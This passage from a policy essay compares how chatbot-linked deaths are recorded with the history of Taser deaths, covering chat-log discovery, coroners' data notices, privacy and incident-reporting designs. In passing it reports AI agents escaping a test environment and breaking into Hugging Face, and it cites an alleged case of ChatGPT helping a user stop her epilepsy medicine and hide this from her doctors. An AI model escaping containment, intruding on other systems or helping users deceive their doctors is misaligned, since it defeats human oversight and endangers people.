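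The largest disclosures have come from copyright litigation and were unrelated to injury. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In March a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce tens of millions of logs (Schliep, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*, 2026).

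A sample that large could also help safety research. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a dangerous reply, 20 million would contain about 2,000. But confidentiality rules limit who may read the logs and why, and researchers couldn't match anonymous chats to death records. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary and deleted chats, which are probably the ones people most wanted to hide.

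### Regulators, coroners and researchers

American regulators can also get evidence by suing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Those suits let the states demand internal documents, though a settlement could end the cases before the public sees much.

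Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can require companies to give it information for a coroner's investigation into a child's death (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2025). Since 30 September 2025, it has also had to order companies to preserve the child's data when a coroner gives it certain details. These orders need to be made quickly because some platforms automatically delete the data of inactive users (Ofcom, 2025).

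At first, securing a dead child's data depended on the coroner thinking to ask for it. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, coroners in England and Wales will have to notify Ofcom when a child aged 5 to 17 dies, with some exceptions. The House of Lords argued over those exceptions in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Ministers wanted to let a coroner skip the notice if the data was "of no relevance to a child's death". The sponsor of a rival amendment called this too broad, and she had a point, because a coroner can hardly judge whether a conversation is relevant before anyone has read it.

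It is unclear how far the procedure applies to chatbots. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (February 2026) noted that standalone chatbots did not fit neatly within the Online Safety Act, on which Ofcom's powers depend. The government planned to make chatbot providers protect users from illegal content, but that is a different duty from preserving records. The procedure also excludes adults, including the 30-year-old man in the invented case.

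Researchers have less access than either group. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, but this covers a chatbot only if regulators designate it as one of these. In the United States, researchers generally have to rely on what companies publish and what users choose to share.

### What a chat log leaves out

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in Seattle in February 2026. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say that the dose fell to zero and that the chatbot helped her hide this from her doctors (Colliander 2026, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*). The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

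The chats could show what ChatGPT advised and when, but showing that she followed the advice would take blood tests, pharmacy records or leftover pills. The family would also have to show that she probably would have lived if she had kept taking her medicine, because people who take it sometimes die this way too.

A log also contains only what the user typed. It omits arguments at home, conversations with a doctor and messages to a different chatbot. A user who says a question is for a novel may be lying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that a "full reading" of Adam Raine's chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. A full reading might well weaken the family's account, but it cannot establish what he would have done without the messages he received.

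Unlike Taser investigators, AI investigators can give the same conversation to a safer model and see how it would have replied. This requires the exact version of the original model, its instructions and any information it had stored about the user. Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies need to preserve this kind of context as well as the messages. But investigators would still have to guess how the person would have responded to the safer model's reply.

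### Privacy and wider access

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and much of what they say concerns other people who never consented. In the copyright case, OpenAI argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. The newspapers replied that their lawyers and experts had obeyed the court's confidentiality rules for two years. This reply addresses the fear of a leak better than it addresses the objection to strangers reading private conversations at all.

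Some users object to outsiders reading their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that outside companies already review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. Removing names helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. Safety also suffers if people in distress stop confiding in a chatbot, or delete their conversations, because they expect someone else to read them.

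Part of the answer is to separate keeping a record from disclosing it. Under Britain's preservation notices, a company can keep a dead child's data without anyone reading it until the coroner asks for it. A similar rule for adults would have preserved the man's temporary chats, and it would have intruded very little on his privacy if nobody had reason to open them.

Disclosure could also be limited to deaths. At the global suicide rate, fewer than two in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide in any week. Giving a coroner those users' recent conversations would leave nearly all users' conversations undisclosed. The coroner could keep the conversations confidential and publish only the findings.

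But researchers can't tell whether a particular kind of reply is dangerous by studying only the conversations of people who died. They would also need chats from similar users who survived. Secure access would help with this, because researchers could run their analysis on the company's computers, or on those of a trusted third party, and take away only totals. The company would still control which chats were available, so someone independent would have to check that none were missing.

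## Does the Taser precedent carry over to AI

Taser deaths went uncounted largely because of who died, who held the evidence and who had to report, and other products can share those features. The argument that AI monitoring will repeat the Taser's history has five steps:

1. The harm falls on people for whom another explanation is at hand, such as an illness or a drug.
2. The seller holds the best data and has reason to dispute that its product was the cause.
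3. No authority has to collect every suspected case.
4. Where all of this is true, outsiders build the record late and its findings stay contested.
5. All of it is true of some AI harms.

If so, monitoring of those harms will follow the same course unless outsiders get the seller's data or an authority starts collecting every suspected case. The fourth step is the easiest to challenge because it generalises from very few past examples.

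### Another explanation

The Taser's history suggests that it matters whether a death can be attributed to something else. The manufacturer accepted the Taser's role in some deaths from falls and fires, which drugs or heart disease could seldom explain, but rejected it in deaths from cardiac arrest, which they often could. It also had another reason to reject the cardiac deaths, because admitting that the current could stop a heart would have cast doubt on the safety of every shock to the chest.

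Lawsuits over chatbots also involve rival explanations for a death. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her epilepsy medicine, but her epilepsy could have killed her even if she had kept taking it. As of late October, no court had tested the claim that stopping the medicine contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is already in distress, so the company can nearly always argue that the distress came first.

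### The seller's data and motives

The argument assumes that a company holds the evidence of harm from its product, which was only partly true of Tasers. Police held the weapons' logs and the video, and medical examiners held the autopsies. A chatbot company holds the whole conversation, which is often the only record of what its product did, so this assumption fits chatbots better than Tasers.

Chatbot companies also have reason to dispute causation. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning law group, announced three suits over a 15-year-old's death and harm to mental health.

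Other manufacturers have behaved as Taser International did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim's comparison of nine industries, describes how carmakers denied that defects existed and gave confusing answers when the US vehicle safety regulator was vague about which documents they had to hand over. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that firms keep fewer records when they expect opponents to use them in court, so a duty to report can reduce the evidence it depends on.

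### Who has to collect the cases

No US authority is required to collect reports of every death in which someone suspects a chatbot played a role. The AI reporting laws in California and New York are mainly about catastrophes, and California's SB 53 did not cover even a conspicuous incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

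Outsiders can't read the reports of qualifying incidents, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. The Legislature also required the Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, to send its own report to lawmakers and the governor. The Office's report might show how many incidents there were, but a researcher would need the individual cases to check what companies left out.

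### Does the pattern repeat?

Medical errors in American hospitals are a second case. The patients were already ill, the hospitals held the records and feared lawsuits, and no federal law created a central reporting system. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares New York's mandatory state system, which recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, with a voluntary national system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period.

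The mandate probably explains less of the difference than those figures suggest, because the Joint Commission asked only about events that caused death or severe harm. Still, a difference of more than sixty to one is hard to explain by definitions alone. The hospital case supports the fourth step, but two cases chosen for their similarity can't establish a general rule.

The evidence from AI is weaker than it looks. Outsiders detected nearly all the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues examined, but problems that companies catch themselves may never become public. Mumtaz and colleagues judged that the EU's monitoring rule was at least partly met in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. But they treated the way an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring, and this method produced much of the gap.

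The word "late" also needs qualifying, because the first alarm about Tasers came fairly soon and it was the thorough count that took another decade. American police adopted Tasers widely after 2000, *The Arizona Republic* had a list of deaths by 2005, and Reuters published its much fuller count in 2017. ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Four years later there are dozens of lawsuits and a few database entries about individual deaths, which is roughly where the Taser record stood at the same stage, even though the AI Incident Database had opened to the public in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

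### Which AI harms fit

The argument covers some AI harms much better than others:

| Harm | Is another explanation likely? | Who holds the best evidence? | Must someone report every suspected case? | Fit with the Taser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after long chatbot conversations | Yes | The company | No | Good |
| Illness after a chatbot's medical advice | Yes | The company and the patient's doctors | No | Good |
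| Unfair refusal of a job or benefit | Yes | The employer or agency, and its supplier | Not in most places | Good |
| Self-driving car crash | Sometimes | The company, but police and witnesses see the result | Yes, for many US crashes | Poor |
| Leak of customers' data | Seldom | The company, but outsiders may find the data | Often, under breach laws | Poor |
| Agent breaking into another company | Seldom | Both companies | Not under SB 53 in the Hugging Face case | Poor |

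For the AI harms that fit the Taser precedent poorly, someone other than the seller can see that something went wrong. Hugging Face, for example, could examine its own systems without OpenAI's permission. A benefits claimant, by contrast, may not know that software made the decision, and may in fact have been ineligible.

### What AI has that the Taser lacked

AI got reporting laws sooner than Tasers did. SB 53 took effect just over three years after ChatGPT's launch, while there is still no comprehensive federal requirement to report Taser use. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. On that view, a narrow first law is not a serious problem if lawmakers widen it as they learn.

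State governments can act fast. About two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to shut models down in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

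But the governor's office justified them by citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, and its main proposals do not mention the deaths of individual users. Lawmakers widen a law in response to the harms they can see. Deaths that occur one at a time and have disputed causes may never prompt a change, so early legislation only partly answers the argument.

A better objection is that some developers publish data about harm. OpenAI's figures on suicide and self-harm allowed Mengesha and colleagues to estimate a trend for all US chatbot users:

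| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot replied badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

Chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation while the total number of bad replies grew. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave that conclusion only 59% weight. Taser International never published the data needed for a similar calculation.

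Google had published no equivalent figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot, by May 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 15% for openness about their models' effects in use, the worst result in any area. A company's voluntary publication weakens the argument only as it applies to that company, and only while it keeps publishing.

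Another objection is that a record that builds up slowly is of little use when models change so quickly. Police used the Taser X26 for many years, so a study that took five years could still guide them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and by October had updated how the model handled sensitive conversations. By the time a court rules on a death, the company may have withdrawn the model involved.

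AI models change more often than Tasers do, which makes disputes about their harms harder to settle. A company can answer each finding by saying that it has fixed the problem, and outsiders then have to start collecting evidence again. Some faults will recur in later models, such as safeguards that tend to weaken in long conversations. The Taser record is a better guide to those faults than to the error rate of any one version.

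The most important difference is that a developer can correct a fault in a chatbot for every user at once. When Taser International changed its advice about chest shots in 2009, thousands of officers had to learn to aim lower. Under-reporting therefore matters less for AI, because one well-documented conversation may be enough to show what needs changing, and an engineer can repair a fault without knowing how many people it hurt.

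The developer still needs a count of cases to know whether the repair worked, or whether the fault is common enough to justify making the chatbot more cautious with everyone else. A central fix also doesn't reach models whose weights the developer has published, since anyone can keep running an old copy. An update that introduces a fault reaches everyone as quickly as one that repairs a fault.

### Aviation, medicines, vehicles and cybersecurity

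Writers on AI reporting usually look to industries with better records than the Taser's. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, for example, cites aviation and medicine to argue that Britain needs a reporting system for AI. Each precedent worked for reasons that may not apply to AI.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to the fact that NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The industry also helped design the system.

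American railways copied aviation's confidential reporting system, with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. So confidentiality and a neutral host are not enough. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reporting works best for risks that everyone involved wants to reduce. A pilot who reports a near miss may face the same danger on the next flight, but an AI company's employees seldom share the danger to a suicidal user. Competing AI companies also guard technical details closely.

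**Medicines and medical devices.** One analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimated that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, filed 90% of the reports in the main federal database. Doctors and patients can also report. Compliance can be poor even where reporting is mandatory, and Bommasani and colleagues give vaccine reactions as an example. Medicine often has an independent witness in the doctor, but a chatbot user may have no doctor who knows what the chatbot advised.

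US regulators investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After a 2021 order made reporting such crashes mandatory, they received 522 reports in less than two years, according to Dixon and Frase. The figures aren't directly comparable, because investigators choose only some crashes and more cars had the software later. But the order clearly brought in many cases that officials would otherwise have had to find themselves.

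Investigators also have recorders that capture what a vehicle did. A chat log can serve the same purpose, provided someone outside the company can get it.

**Cybersecurity.** The United States relied for years on companies to share information about cyberattacks voluntarily. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major attacks within 72 hours. State laws on data breaches show that the wording of a reporting requirement affects how well it works. Wei and Heim cite a study in which compulsory reporting to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had taken the encryption key as well. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

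An AI law that covers only harm a model "led to" gives companies a similar way to avoid reporting. Too many rules can also be a problem. By 2023, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, and some duplicated others.

Pesticides may be a closer match for chatbots than any of these, because exposure is spread across farms and kitchens and the symptoms can have other causes. Wei and Heim describe a network in which poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state agencies all pass on reports. It relies on people who see the victims rather than on the manufacturer. Crisis lines, emergency departments and coroners could do the same for chatbots if their staff routinely asked about chatbot use.

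### Designing a system for disputed harms

Dixon and Frase propose three reporting channels: compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from others in the industry, and reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate the most serious incidents. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published their proposal, later listed the standard information that each compulsory report should contain. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because fear of punishment discourages people from reporting.

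A compulsory reporting channel would have filled the largest gap in the Taser record. For chatbots, it should start with the complaints that companies receive. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. The sister in the invented suicide case also wrote to the chatbot company. A rule requiring the company to forward every complaint alleging a death, whatever the company thought of the cause, would have sent hers to a government official.

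Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, precisely defined set of harms and widening it after regular reviews, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones. This is sensible if the definition limits reports by outcome, but if it limits them by cause, reviewers will never see the cases with a disputed cause that might persuade them to widen it.

The Taser's history counts more heavily against another of their suggestions, that a developer could be exempt from some compulsory reporting if it does enough testing before release and publishes a summary. Taser International could also cite tests, but those tests gave police little information about people who were ill, drugged or shocked repeatedly. Good test results don't justify ending the collection of evidence about people the tests left out.

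*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) takes nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research as its models. AI providers would decide in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurred. This could work for threats to national security, where the government would push for a broad definition. For disputed injuries, it would let companies choose which cases count, as Taser International did when it accepted only 24 deaths.

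These proposals would solve different parts of the problem. Compulsory collection can produce an earlier and more complete record, but carmakers kept disputing defects even under a regulator with legal powers. Settling what caused a case also requires the seller's data. The conclusion that either change would be enough is therefore slightly too optimistic.

### Four predictions

These predictions are inferences from the Taser history and the evidence above, and none comes from the works cited. The probabilities are rough judgements.

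1. **No official count (85%).** By 31 December 2028, no US federal or state agency will have published a count of deaths linked to chatbots that draws on reports companies had to file. One such count would refute this. It would not refute the argument if a new law had required the reports, since the argument allows for that.
2. **Few death certificates (90%).** By the same date, fewer than ten publicly known US death certificates will name a chatbot or other AI system as a cause or contributing factor in a suicide. Ten or more would refute this.
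3. **No admission (85%).** By the same date, OpenAI will not have accepted, in court or in public, that ChatGPT's replies contributed to a particular user's suicide. A single admission would refute this, but a settlement without one, or a jury's verdict against the company, would not.
4. **A quick response to visible harm (65%).** By 31 December 2027, California will have adopted a law or regulation that would require a developer to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, even if nobody was injured. If the date passes without one, the prediction is wrong. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor may not share his priorities.
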